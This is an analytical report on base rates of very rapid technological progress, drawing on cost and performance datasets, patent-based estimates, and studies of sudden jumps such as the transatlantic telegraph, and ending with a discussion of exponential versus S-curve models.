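Better software can also reduce the computation needed to solve a problem. The best-measured example is linear programming, which finds the cheapest plan that satisfies a set of limits, such as how much each factory should ship to each shop. Mixed-integer problems, in which some of the answers must be whole numbers because a company can't send half a lorry, are much harder to solve.

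Two commercial programs, CPLEX and Gurobi, have dominated mixed-integer optimization, and researchers can run their old and new versions on the same computer. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that speed on 1,892 mixed-integer problems doubled every 13 months for 21 years from software improvements alone. That is 1.90x a year, or about 680,000-fold in total. The true gain may be larger, because the test stopped any search that ran past a time limit, which probably made the older versions look better than they were.

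*The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015), a statistics paper that relies on these solvers, estimates that software improvements made them 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015, or 1.76x a year. It estimates that hardware improvements made them about 570,000 times faster between 1993 and 2015, or 1.83x a year. Together, these made the solvers about 450 billion times faster, or 3.2x a year, and no other case here stayed above 2x a year for so long.

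However, the hardware estimate is too high for a comparison of costs, because it appears to track the world's fastest supercomputer. Nordhaus lists the leading machine of June 1993 at 59.7 gigaflops (billions of arithmetic operations per second). Multiplying that by 570,000 gives 34 million gigaflops, about the speed of the leading machine in 2015. Supercomputers set records partly because governments buy more processors for them, and their processing power is expensive. IBM's Blue Horizon cost about 34 times as much per calculation in 2002 as a Dell PC did in 2004.

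The rates from Nordhaus and from Coyle and Hampton give a fairer estimate of the hardware gain. They imply that computation became about 7,000 times cheaper between 1993 and 2015, or 1.49x a year. With the software gain included, the cost of solving a mixed-integer problem fell by about 2.6x a year over those 22 years. That rate is still well above the threshold, and the cost is measured at constant quality, although it excludes the price of the software licence.

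The software estimate is also imperfect because cumulative speed-ups like this one are usually calculated by multiplying the gains of successive versions, measured on sets of problems that change along the way. A typical problem from 1991 may therefore not run 780,000 times faster on the same computer. Speed-ups also vary enormously around the average, since a new technique may make one hopeless problem trivial and do nothing for another.

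The gains came from many separate improvements. Programmers found ways to simplify a problem before solving it, guess good solutions early and add constraints that rule out fractional answers. A stronger theoretical guarantee didn't always make a method faster. As *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) recounts, the ellipsoid method guarantees that running time won't grow exponentially with problem size, but nobody has made it work well in practice. Programmers got far better results from versions of the older simplex method, which has no such guarantee.

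Another test used SAT solvers, programs that look for true and false values that satisfy a long list of logical conditions. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes an experiment in which researchers ran solvers from 2019 on hardware from 1999, and solvers from the early 2000s on hardware from 2019. Both pairings solved about the same number of problems, so software and hardware contributed about equally over 20 years. The experiment counted problems solved instead of measuring time, so it doesn't give an annual factor of improvement.

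Solvers have benefited less from hardware since 2015 because most run on conventional processors, and the cost of computation on those has hardly fallen. *An Overview of GPU-based First-Order Methods for Linear Programming and Extensions* (2025) describes new methods that suit GPUs. If these methods work on a wide range of problems, users who switch to them could benefit from years of GPU progress all at once.

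### Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries

Solar modules and lithium-ion batteries are known for getting cheaper quickly, but neither comes close to a factor of 2 a year. The price of solar modules fell by an average factor of 1.14 a year from 1975 to 2022, and by a factor of 1.41 a year in the best five years.

Lithium-ion batteries went on sale in 1991, and by the late 2010s the price of a given amount of storage had fallen by a factor of roughly 30 to 40. That is an improvement of about 1.14x a year, much the same as solar. At 2x a year, the price would have fallen more than 100-million-fold over the same period. Solar and batteries both transformed their industries because modest price declines continued for decades and eventually made them cheaper than the alternatives.

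### The cases side by side

The table below gives the fastest sustained period in each series, or the whole series where only an average is available. The figures for hard disks, transistors and laser diodes are therefore low relative to the others, because their averages include slow years. The rate also depends on when the data end. Farmer and Lafond's data for DNA sequencing stop in 2013 and give 2.3x a year, compared with 1.80x for the full series.

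Apart from DNA sequencing, four rows reach 2x for solving a fixed task or for a record. Two of these, light intensity and components per chip, are records.

| Technology | Kind of figure | Period | Length | Annual factor | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | Cost, adjusted for read quality | 2007–2011 | 4 years | 5.5x | 1.29x a year to 2022 |
| Peak light intensity | Record | 1960–1976 | 16 years | 4.2x | No progress for 19 years |
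| Mixed-integer problems, software and hardware | Constant-quality cost (estimate) | 1993–2015 | 22 years | 2.6x | Little further gain from conventional processors |
| Computation | Constant-quality cost | 1985–1995 | 10 years | 2.1x | 1.84x a year to 2006, then much slower |
| Components per chip | Record | 1959–1975 | 16 years | 2.0x | Doubling about every two years |
| Mixed-integer problems, software only | Speed on fixed hardware | 21 years of releases | 21 years | 1.9x | Later rate unclear |
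| DRAM | Constant-quality price | 1995–1999 | 5 years | 1.9x | Roughly flat from 2011 to 2016 |
| Hard disks | Cost or price | Whole series | 20 years | 1.8x | Much slower since about 2010 |
| Transistors | Cost or price | Whole series | 38 years | 1.65x | 1.20x a year at Intel, 2002–2014 |
| Laser diodes | Cost or price | Whole series | 13 years | 1.4x | Later rate unclear |
| Solar modules | Price | 2008–2013 | 5 years | 1.4x | 1.12x a year to 2022 |
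| Lithium-ion batteries | Price (approximate) | 1991 to late 2010s | About 27 years | 1.14x | Prices still falling |
| Optical fibre | Record | 1975–2000 | 25 years | No rate available | Stalled from 1985 to 1990, then resumed |

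## How common are such rates across technologies?

DNA sequencing, memory chips and optimisation software attract attention because they improved so quickly. To show how unusual they are, a base rate also has to count the technologies that improved slowly or not at all. Two collections of measurements do this, one covering the costs of 66 products and the other the performance of 30 technologies. A third study covers 1,757 technologies, spanning almost the whole American patent system, but it predicts their rates of improvement from patent citations instead of measuring them.

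### The costs of 66 products

Farmer and Lafond took most of their data from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database, whose compilers searched the literature for cost figures. The series range in length from eight years for sorbitol, a sweetener, to 79 years for American milk. The table below sorts them by sector.

| Sector | Series | No significant improvement | Fastest improver | Above 1.41x a year | Above 2x a year |
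|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 43 | 4 | Polyester fibre, 1.13x | 0 | 0 |
| Energy | 10 | 6 | Solar modules, 1.11x | 0 | 0 |
| Computer hardware | 4 | 0 | Hard disks, 1.79x | 4 | 0 |
| Consumer durables | 4 | 1 | American cars, 1.08x | 0 | 0 |
| Food | 4 | 2 | Japanese beer, 1.03x | 0 | 0 |
| Genomics | 1 | 0 | DNA sequencing, 2.3x | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 66 | 13 | | 5 | 1 |

DNA sequencing is the only one of the 66 products that became more than 2x cheaper a year. The five products that outpaced Moore's law (1.41x) are the dataset's only ones from computer hardware and genomics. Laser diodes, the slowest of the five, became 1.43x cheaper a year, while the next fastest product, polyester fibre, became only 1.13x cheaper. The median product became about 1.06x cheaper a year, which halves its cost in 12 years.

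Farmer and Lafond wanted to forecast technologies that were improving, so they dropped the 13 series without statistically significant improvement. Their test compares the average yearly fall in cost with the size of the fluctuations around it. American corn and electric cookers both became about 2% cheaper a year, but the price of corn fluctuated about four times as much, so only the cookers passed. A base rate has to include all 13, because it should count technologies whether or not they improved. One series in 66 (1.5%) is very rapid when they are included, compared with one in 53 (1.9%) when they are dropped.

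Even the count of one is uncertain. Sequencing costs fell so unevenly that the 95% confidence interval for their average improvement is about 1.4x to 3.9x a year. For hard disks, it is 1.5x to 2.1x. (Both intervals assume that yearly changes are independent and normally distributed.) The true number of series above the threshold could therefore be zero, one or two. Extending the sequencing data to 2022 would leave no very rapid series.

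### The performance of 30 technologies

Because prices can miss improvements in quality, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have measured performance instead. They choose a measure of what the technology does for its buyers, such as watts per dollar for solar modules, collect values over many years, and fit an exponential curve to find the log rate (Benson and Magee, 2015, *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*).

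*Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to 28 technologies. Steady exponential growth fitted all of them fairly well, accounting for more than 70% of the variation in log performance. Replacing time with the number of patents issued, as a measure of inventive effort, gave a very poor fit for nine of the 28. This is some justification for stating base rates per year.

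Triulzi and Magee (2020) published the underlying data in *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains*, adding permanent magnets and hybrid corn. The rates below come from their log rates.

| Annual factor | Number | Technologies |
|---|---|---|
| 2x or more | 0 | None |
| 1.41x to 2x | 8 | Optical communication (1.92x), wireless communication (1.66x), MRI scanners (1.61x), memory chips (1.54x), 3D printing (1.46x), CT scanners, processors and LEDs (1.44x each) |
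| 1.2x to 1.41x | 5 | Speed of computation (1.39x), magnetic storage (1.38x), genome sequencing (1.34x), optical storage (1.31x), photolithography (1.27x) |
| 1.05x to 1.2x | 12 | Cameras, power transmission, capacitors, fuel cells, wired communication, passenger aircraft, solar modules, superconductors, wind turbines, flywheels, batteries, combustion engines |
| Below 1.05x | 5 | Permanent magnets, incandescent lamps, milling machines, electric motors, hybrid corn |

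None of the 30 technologies reaches 2x a year. Optical communication comes closest, on a measure that includes cost, which the fibre records do not. The data cover only 1988 to 2002.

More than a quarter of the technologies outpaced Moore's law, compared with 8% of those in Farmer and Lafond's data. Ten others improved by between 1.15x and 1.40x a year, a range in which Farmer and Lafond have no series. That gap probably comes from which products they could find costs for, and there is no reason to think that technologies divide naturally into fast and slow.

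The MIT rates also have weaknesses. Triulzi and Magee fitted each trend only to record-breaking values, meaning those better than every earlier value. Records can't get worse, so this method could never give a negative rate to a technology that declined, such as American nuclear power, whose costs rose. It also makes it easier to get a good exponential fit. The dataset is small too, with 398 observations for all 30 technologies and only five each for 3D printing and fuel cells.

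The rate of improvement also depends on how performance is measured. *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* (2016) draws on 71 measures of performance for 27 technologies. For computation, Triulzi and Magee used calculations per second, regardless of what the machine cost. Nordhaus included the cost and found much faster improvement, about 1.9x a year from 1980 to 2006.

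Six technologies appear in both collections, though with different measures and dates.

| Technology | Annual factor, Farmer and Lafond | Annual factor, Triulzi and Magee | Triulzi and Magee's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 1.11x | 1.10x | Watts per dollar |
| Wind turbines | 1.04x (Denmark) | 1.10x | Watts per dollar |
| Memory chips | 1.57x | 1.54x | Transistors per chip |
| Transistors and processors | 1.65x | 1.44x | Transistors per chip |
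| Hard disks and magnetic storage | 1.79x | 1.38x | Bits per unit of volume |
| DNA sequencing | 2.3x | 1.34x | Bases read per dollar |

The rates for solar modules and memory chips agree closely between the two collections. The rates for DNA sequencing differ mostly because the data cover different years. Triulzi and Magee's series runs from 1970 to 2004, before second-generation machines, while Farmer and Lafond's covers 2001 to 2013. DNA sequencing therefore counts as very rapid in Farmer and Lafond's collection but misses the threshold by a wide margin in Triulzi and Magee's.

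### Predicting rates from patents

The 30 measured technologies account for less than 15% of American patents. To cover the rest, Anuraag Singh of MIT worked with Triulzi and Magee on a way to predict improvement rates from patent records alone. According to MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, more than 80% of the 1,757 technologies they examined improve by less than 25% a year. The rates range from 2% for mechanical skin treatment for hair removal and wrinkles to 216% for a type of software for exchanging information across several channels.

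The method starts by sorting patents into technologies. The American and international classification systems divide inventions differently, and patents in a matching pair of classes usually belong to the same technology. For milling machines, Benson and Magee used American class 409 and international class B23C. Singh's team extended this approach to 97% of American patents.

Triulzi and Magee next calculated each patent's centrality in the citation network. Patents cite earlier patents, forming chains of citations, and a patent is central if many of the chains that link older patents to newer ones pass through it. Because citation habits change over time, they compared each patent's centrality with its value in 1,000 randomised versions of the network, then ranked the result against patents filed in the same year to get a score between 0 and 1. A technology's score is the average score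 of the patents that its own patents cite.

The last step turns that score into a rate. Triulzi, Alstott and Magee (2020), in *Estimating technology performance improvement rates by mining patent data*, compared many patent measures by fitting a regression to a random half of the 30 measured technologies, predicting the rates of the other half, and repeating the exercise with new halves. The centrality of cited patents was the most reliable predictor and accounted for 64% of the variance in improvement rates. The estimates that Triulzi and Magee list for the 30 technologies closely follow the formula

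estimated log rate ≈ 0.008 × exp(6.2 × centrality)

A fit to their table gives these coefficients. Wind turbines, for instance, have a centrality of 0.34 and an estimated improvement of 1.07x a year; the measured rate is 1.10x. Wireless communication has a centrality of 0.64 and an estimated improvement of 1.53x a year; the measured rate is 1.66x.

For nine of the 30 technologies, the estimated log rate is more than double or less than half the measured one, even though the regression was fitted to these same technologies. One of the nine is genome sequencing, which has an estimated improvement of 1.13x a year, so a search for very rapid technologies that relied on patents would have missed the best-known example.

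**The highest rates are the least certain.** Under the formula above, a technology needs a centrality of about 0.72 for its estimate to reach 2x a year. Of the 30 measured technologies, only electronic computation scores that high, at 0.78. The formula estimates that it improves 2.8x a year, but the measured rate is 1.39x. Nordhaus's figure of 1.9x would reduce the error but not remove it. Every prediction of very rapid progress therefore depends on a part of the curve with only one measurement, which the regression overestimated.

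If Singh's team used roughly the same formula, the technology with the 216% rate must have a centrality of 0.8 to 0.9, higher than anything in the measured group. The formula is exponential, so an extra 0.1 of centrality multiplies the estimated log rate by 1.9. A small error in centrality or in the slope of the curve would therefore change the top values greatly. In an earlier draft of the study, the highest rate was 228.8%, for a different technology, client-server software for managing networks.

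It is unclear whether 216% means an improvement of 3.2x or 8.7x a year. As an ordinary percentage increase, it is 3.2x, but the MIT researchers often write log rates as percentages, and a log rate of 2.16 is 8.7x a year. For example, *Dependence of technological improvement on artifact interactions* gives a range of 3 to 65% for the measured technologies, and 65% matches the log rate of 0.651 for optical communication, which improved by 92% a year. MIT News doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because its chart puts processors at 36.5%, close to their measured log rate, while its text gives 42% for Moore's law, close to the ordinary percentage.

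The estimates are more reliable for the bulk of the distribution. Most technologies have centralities within the measured range, and the ambiguity hardly matters at low rates, since 25% a year means 1.25x on one reading and 1.28x on the other. The finding that more than 80% of technologies improve more slowly than 25% a year also fits the measured costs, which show the same for 61 of 66 products. However, a regression that accounts for 64% of the variance produces estimates that are less spread out than the true rates. Some technologies with unremarkable estimates will in fact be improving fast, as sequencing was, and others will hardly be improving at all.

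MIT News reports that Singh's team founded a company, TechNext, to develop the method and applied for a patent on it, so they have a commercial interest in its accuracy. Independent measurements of a few of the software technologies at the top of their list would be a valuable test of the method.

### Which technologies get counted?

Farmer and Lafond say they selected series mainly by availability. Much of their chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so two-thirds of the dataset describes one industry, in many cases during its post-war expansion. The 43 chemical series are not independent tests, because many of the products share raw materials and customers. Three pairs seem to be near-duplicates, since the table lists low-density polyethylene, aluminium and magnesium twice each under slightly different names.

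The heavy weight on chemicals lowers the base rate. If each of the six sectors counted equally, the share of very rapid technologies would be one in six instead of one in 66, because genomics has only one series, and it is very rapid. Neither weighting is obviously right, and both results depend on that one series.

Adding more commodities would lower the base rate further. Farmer and Lafond mention that they and colleagues examined more than 100 minerals, and that none changed in price by as much as a factor of ten over a century. Counting 100 minerals as technologies would reduce the share with very rapid progress from 1.5% to 0.6%. Whether minerals should be counted depends on the question, because the price of copper, for example, reflects how much easily reached ore is left as well as improvements in mining methods.

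Farmer and Lafond tested whether their results on how forecast errors grow over time depended on the choice of data. They repeated the analysis 10,000 times, each time discarding a random half of the improving technologies, and the results held up. But this test can't show what the share of fast technologies would be in a more representative collection. The dataset contains many chemicals, and a random half of it will usually contain about the same proportion of them.

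Researchers are more likely to track a technology that is changing quickly, which biases the count in the opposite direction. NHGRI's sequencing figures and Moore's component counts both exist because someone noticed rapid progress and kept a record. The MIT researchers looked for long series from credible sources on as many technologies as possible. Eight of their 30 technologies store, transmit or process information, compared with four of Farmer and Lafond's 66.

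This difference accounts for part of the gap between the two collections. Ten of the 30 MIT technologies (33%) have a log rate above 0.3 (1.35x a year), compared with 8% of Farmer and Lafond's. If information technologies made up the same small share of the MIT collection as they do of Farmer and Lafond's, the 33% would fall to about 22%. The rest of the gap comes from technologies such as medical scanners, LEDs and 3D printers, which, unlike most bulk chemicals, were young and closely watched when their series began.

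Both collections probably also leave out many failed technologies. A technology has to stay on sale for about a decade before anyone can compile a long cost series, and products that stay too expensive seldom last that long. Leaving them out makes technology in general appear to improve faster than it does. But researchers often begin a series only once a product has an established market, so they may miss rapid improvement in its first years.

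Neither collection contains any software, which is the most serious omission. Singh told MIT News that researchers have rarely, if ever, made long-run measurements of performance in software or clinical medicine. Yet Magee says that the technologies predicted to outpace Moore's law are mostly based on software and algorithms. The best long series for software measures the speed of programs for mixed-integer optimisation, which rose by a factor of 1.8 to 1.9 a year on fixed hardware. That is very fast by the standards of either collection, but one series isn't enough to tell whether other software improves at a similar pace.

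### The base rate under three definitions

The two measured collections cover 90 different technologies. Six appear in both, and each of these is counted once, using the higher of its two rates. The table separates computing and communications from everything else.

| Average over the whole series | All 90 technologies | Computing and communications (9) | Everything else (81) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 2x a year | 1 (1.1%) | 0 | 1 (1.2%) |
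| At least 1.41x a year | 11 (12%) | 6 (67%) | 5 (6%) |

The base rate is about 1% under the strictest definition, which requires an average of at least 2x a year over the whole series. Only one of the 90 cases meets it, so the 95% confidence interval extends up to 6%. The true uncertainty is larger because the cases are not a random sample and are not independent.

Lowering the threshold to the pace of Moore's law raises the base rate to 12%, but the rate depends heavily on the reference class. Two-thirds of the computing and communications technologies kept up with Moore's law, compared with only one in 16 of the others. We should therefore expect much faster progress from a new technology if we know that it processes information. Even so, none of the nine averaged 2x a year over its whole series.

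A third definition requires a run of at least four years at 2x a year or more, regardless of what happened before or afterwards. It suits comparisons with a technology that has been improving very fast for only a few years. DNA sequencing qualifies because of how quickly its cost fell between 2007 and 2011. The chance of other products in Farmer and Lafond's dataset qualifying can be roughly estimated from their average rates of change and yearly fluctuations. If yearly changes are independent and normally distributed, hard disks had a 24% chance of passing the threshold in any given four years, DRAM 10%, transistors 5% and laser diodes 1%. The chance is negligible for all the remaining products.

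Dividing each series into separate four-year blocks gives an expected 1.7 further technologies with at least one such run. Runs can also straddle two blocks, so the expected total, including sequencing, is about three or four of the 66, or roughly 5%. This may be an overestimate, because the calculation gives DRAM a better than even chance of having had a four-year run at 2x a year, but Flamm's price index for DRAM reached only 1.87x a year in its best period, from 1995 to 1999.

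## How often does a technology improve in a sudden jump?

Sometimes a technology gains decades of progress in a single step. Such a jump, or discontinuity, is different from sustained rapid progress, and either can happen without the other. For example, *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the record height for buildings rose very slowly, from 5 to 13 metres over about 7,000 years, before jumping to 62.5 metres with the Pyramid of Djoser in about 2650 BC.

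Telecommunications is the opposite case. The record for data rate multiplied by distance grew enormously between 1840 and 2015, but AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) found no single step worth more than ten years of earlier progress. (AI Impacts has since found errors on that page, but doubts that they affect this conclusion.)

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

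To find jumps, AI Impacts compares each new record with the trend before it. For a trend that rises in a straight line,

size of jump in years = (new value − previous value) ÷ earlier gain per year − years since the previous value

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) gives the example of a measure that has been rising by two units a year. If it then rises from 600 to 800 in five years, it has made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. Because this calculation subtracts the years that passed, a long pause followed by catching up with the old trend doesn't count as a jump. For an exponential trend, the same calculation is applied to the logarithms of the values.

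AI Impacts calls a jump large if it equals at least 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and moderate if it equals 10 to 100 years. This classification depends on judgement, as AI Impacts (2019) explains. A researcher decides whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and when it began, then calculates the average rate between its first and last points. AI Impacts calls the jump robust if the researcher also judges that the trend was clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

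The first transatlantic telegraph cable brought a sudden jump in message speed. Before 1858 a message crossed the ocean by ship, which took about nine days at the record speed of 14 knots. The new cable carried a 98-word message from Queen Victoria in 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* uses a message of 140 characters, or about 25 words, which would have taken roughly four hours at the same rate. For a message of that length, the cable was about 53 times faster than a ship, equivalent to a speed of 740 knots.

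AI Impacts puts this jump at 2,085 years. If the earlier trend was a straight line, that implies ships had been gaining about a third of a knot a year. Columbus averaged 5.8 knots on his second voyage in 1493, and a straight line from there to 14 knots in 1858 makes the jump about 32,000 years. An exponential curve through the same two points makes it about 1,600. The jump is large on any of these trends, but its exact size means little because it depends so much on which trend is used.

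Grace also calculates that, at the pace of the Queen's message, a ship would have been faster than the cable for any message longer than about 1,400 words. Conversable Economist's *When Information Flows Became Fast* (2018) notes that President Buchanan's 149-word message took ten hours. At that pace, the limit would be about 3,200 words. The cable also failed within weeks, after about 400 messages, because an engineer raised the voltage and ruined the insulation. A lasting link didn't open until 1866, and AI Impacts counts it as another jump, of 1,335 years.

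Much of the jump comes from measuring speed across the Atlantic. Telegraphs already worked on land, and the record jumped when they became able to cross an ocean. Aircraft caused a similar jump in 1919, after steady progress in both speed and range. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Aeroplanes became faster over the next 16 years, but until 1919 none could fly the 1,600 miles needed to cross without stopping. The first to do so averaged about four times the liners' record speed.

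Grace points out that people could have predicted some of these jumps. A ballistic missile needs a speed of about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so anyone who followed rocket speeds in the 1950s could have foreseen a jump in the record speed for delivering weapons across it.

### Ten large jumps in 38 trends

AI Impacts found ten events that caused a large and robust jump in at least one measure.

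| Event | Date | Measure | Jump in years of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
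| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of delivering weapons | About 500 |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Grace's full results use 38 trends, although Grace gives the number as 37 elsewhere. Twelve of them (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. Twenty (53%) had a jump of at least ten years, including jumps from trends too unclear to count as robust. On average, a trend had about a 0.1% chance per year of a large, robust jump.

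These frequencies are too high for technology in general because the researchers were looking for sudden jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for good examples and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper bound for similar trends. The researchers also studied some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps, which would make the figures too low, but this bias is smaller.

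Jumps were much more common in trends for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years' progress each, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. The three measures closest to value for money had none. Three is a small sample, and Grace notes that these measures were especially hard to track, but they most resemble the cost series in Farmer and Lafond's data.

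A technology can improve suddenly in one feature without clearly becoming more cost-effective. Before 1945, the best explosives were about twice as powerful as the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful, but they were not clearly a cheaper way to produce an explosion. The Great Eastern was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship, and it lost money for years because its owners could never fill it. It may not belong in the table at all, because the navy's largest ships had been growing faster than exponentially. If that was the right trend for all ships, the jump shrinks from 400 years of progress to between 11 and 13.

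Before this count, AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* concluded that jumps of more than about ten years' progress were rare in "natural and desirable metrics". Grace now thinks jumps are more common than she had believed, though still not very common. The two views are compatible if most jumps occur in features that few people are trying to improve, but AI Impacts hasn't tested that explanation.

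**Fast-improving technologies seldom show a jump.** Ten years of progress is a 1.2x gain for a technology that improves by 2% a year, but a 1,024x gain for one that doubles every year. DNA sequencing had been getting cheaper by 1.53x a year when its cost fell 21-fold in the year to October 2008. That fall equaled about seven years of progress at the earlier rate, six more than expected, which is too small a jump for AI Impacts to count as even moderate. Over the full period of fast progress from 2007 to 2011, sequencing got about 12 years ahead of its old trend. A count of jumps can therefore miss very rapid progress.

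### A count that didn't start with jumps

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories of technology. The list's editors had presumably not chosen technologies because they had improved in jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged whether it had ever made a jump and how big the jump was. He concluded that 19 had, 13 might have and 18 probably had not.

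In *Added techprior database*, Sempere (2020) graded 12 of the possible jumps as big: aviation, nuclear weapons, petroleum, printing, spaceflight, rockets, aluminium, radar, radio, cars, transistors and the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA). That is 24% of the 50. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test for a large, robust jump, which would lower the share to about 8%.

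He also estimated how often jumps happen. Leaving out printing, he counted the years from 1750, or from a technology's origin if that came later, to its first big jump. The average was 88 years, or about a 1% chance per year for a technology that jumps at some point. This estimate depends heavily on the starting date. When he included printing and counted from the first mention of each technology, the average rose to 1,055 years and the chance fell to 0.1% a year.

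Sempere's grades are rough. He says in his notes that he knew little about chromatography or bladed weapons. He gave aviation a big jump because the Wright brothers were "more analytical and capable than any before them", which gives a reason for the progress but doesn't measure it. He gave glass only a medium grade, although his notes show that an automatic machine introduced in 1905 cut the cost of making a gross of bottles from $1.80 by hand to 10 to 12 cents. The median product in Farmer and Lafond's data would take more than 45 years to achieve a 15-fold reduction in cost.

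His grade for transistors is also questionable. He based it on the MOSFET, the type of transistor that made dense chips possible. Its inventors demonstrated it in 1959, but in Nordhaus's data the cost of computation fell no faster from 1955 to 1965 than in the decade before.

AI Impacts had studied seven of the 12 technologies that Sempere graded as big, and had found a large, robust jump in three. Applying that share to all 12 gives about five in 50, or 10%, close to his lower estimate. Sempere took the overlap as a sign that his figures were about right, but thought the sample was too small for a more precise conclusion.

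#### Do jumps in spending count?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to Sempere's suggestion that OpenAI's 2020 language model, GPT-3, might have been a jump. OpenAI had noticed that language models improved predictably as they grew, and had paid for a bigger one. Shah argued that a jump in spending is different from a jump in technology, because people can estimate how much anyone could spend.

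He gave the example of a secret American AI programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would have cost about $1 trillion over five years, or 10,000 times as much as the AI projects of the time. But the computation used for AI was then growing so fast that even this programme would have been less than four years ahead of the trend.

Sempere replied that OpenAI had still built a much larger model than anyone else, and sooner than he had expected. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts during training), while Microsoft's largest model, released four months earlier, had 17 billion. Another participant pointed out that spending had also caused several of AI Impacts' jumps. The Manhattan Project, for instance, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Shah agreed, but wanted to separate jumps caused by spending from those caused by discoveries. The distinction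 matters for forecasts because budgets are easier to predict than discoveries, though it doesn't change the number of past jumps.

#### Which measure matters, and to whom?

Another critic argued that with enough hindsight almost anything looks continuous on some graph. European records may show ships growing steadily, but the arrival of European ships was a sudden change for the Aztecs. For this critic, the useful test is whether a development outpaces the people who have to respond to it.

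Sempere answered that he hadn't used hindsight to explain jumps away. For example, he counted radar as a jump even though it improved through many versions during the Second World War, because progress was so fast and German submarines became much less effective. But several versions in a few years are a short run of rapid progress rather than a single step, so his 24% includes some fast trends and is probably too high for jumps alone.

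Another objection was that AI could stay on trend in one measure, such as how well it predicts text, and still jump in another, such as how well it writes code. The more measures people watch, the more likely they are to see a jump in at least one. Neither AI Impacts' rate per trend nor Sempere's rate per technology gives the chance of a jump in at least one of dozens of measures.

### What jumps add to the question of sustained speed

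A technology chosen without regard to its history has a small chance of a jump in any given five years. Sempere's figures imply about 1% for a big jump and 0.4% for a large, robust one, and AI Impacts' average implies 0.5%. The rate may be higher for modern technologies, because nine of AI Impacts' ten large jumps came after 1800, while some of its records go back thousands of years. For AI, Sempere raised his estimates to a 30% chance of ever having a large, robust jump and, if it does, a 2% chance each year. Together, these imply about a 3% chance over five years. He said he had no principled method for this adjustment.

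A single jump can also make progress look sustained when it isn't. If a measure improves 53-fold in one step, as message speed did in 1858, and then doesn't change for the rest of a five-year period, it still averages 2.2x a year over that period. That passes the threshold for very rapid progress, so confirming a run of fast years requires checking each year separately.

Jumps matter more if they mark the start of a faster trend. Grace counted 15 trends whose rate of progress changed sharply, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump in 1987 and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Record light intensity also began to rise faster around the time of a possible jump in 1943.

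Grace suggests that a jump therefore makes further fast progress much more likely, but calls this a quick observation that needs checking. Her count shows what share of changes of pace came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know what share of jumps are followed by a change of pace. The 20 trends with jumps had 88 jumps in total, so if only one jump in each of the 14 trends coincided with a change of pace, that share would be 16%. Some changes of pace were also brief. After the Pyramid of Djoser, the Egyptians raised the height record to 146.5 metres within about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

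## How long do rapid declines last?

There are two main views on how long technological progress continues. Doyne Farmer, François Lafond and Christopher Magee treat it as a noisy exponential. If a technology has become 10% cheaper a year for decades, they expect it to keep doing so on average, with some better and worse years. Others think progress follows an S-curve. It is slow at first, while people learn to make a new design work, then fast, then slow again as the design approaches its limits.

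The S-curve is popular in research on how companies manage innovation. *Innovation Trajectories within the Support of Decisions* (2012) describes a pattern in which long periods of small improvements alternate with upheavals. Performance levels off as a design nears its natural limit, and then a new design starts a new S-curve.

It is hard to tell which view is right while a technology is still improving quickly. The LessWrong entry *technological forecasting* points out that an exponential looks the same as the early part of a logistic curve, the standard S-curve. On a logistic curve,

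current log rate = initial log rate × (1 − share of the ceiling reached)

A technology at 1% of its ceiling therefore still improves at 99% of its initial log rate, and a technology at 10% of its ceiling still improves at 90% of that rate. A fast technology then slows with little warning. A technology with an initial log rate of 0.84 per year, the average for DNA sequencing from 2001 to 2013, would go from 10% to 50% of its ceiling in 2.6 years. Ordinary yearly fluctuations could hide most of the slowdown up to that point, so a good fit to an exponential is weak evidence that the ceiling is far away.

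The two views are compatible if S-curves describe single designs and exponentials describe the service that a series of designs provides. Suppose each design becomes ten times cheaper and then stops improving, and a new design takes over every eight years. The cost of the service falls by an average of 1.33x a year for as long as new designs keep arriving. The length of the decline then depends more on the supply of new designs than on the limits of any one design.

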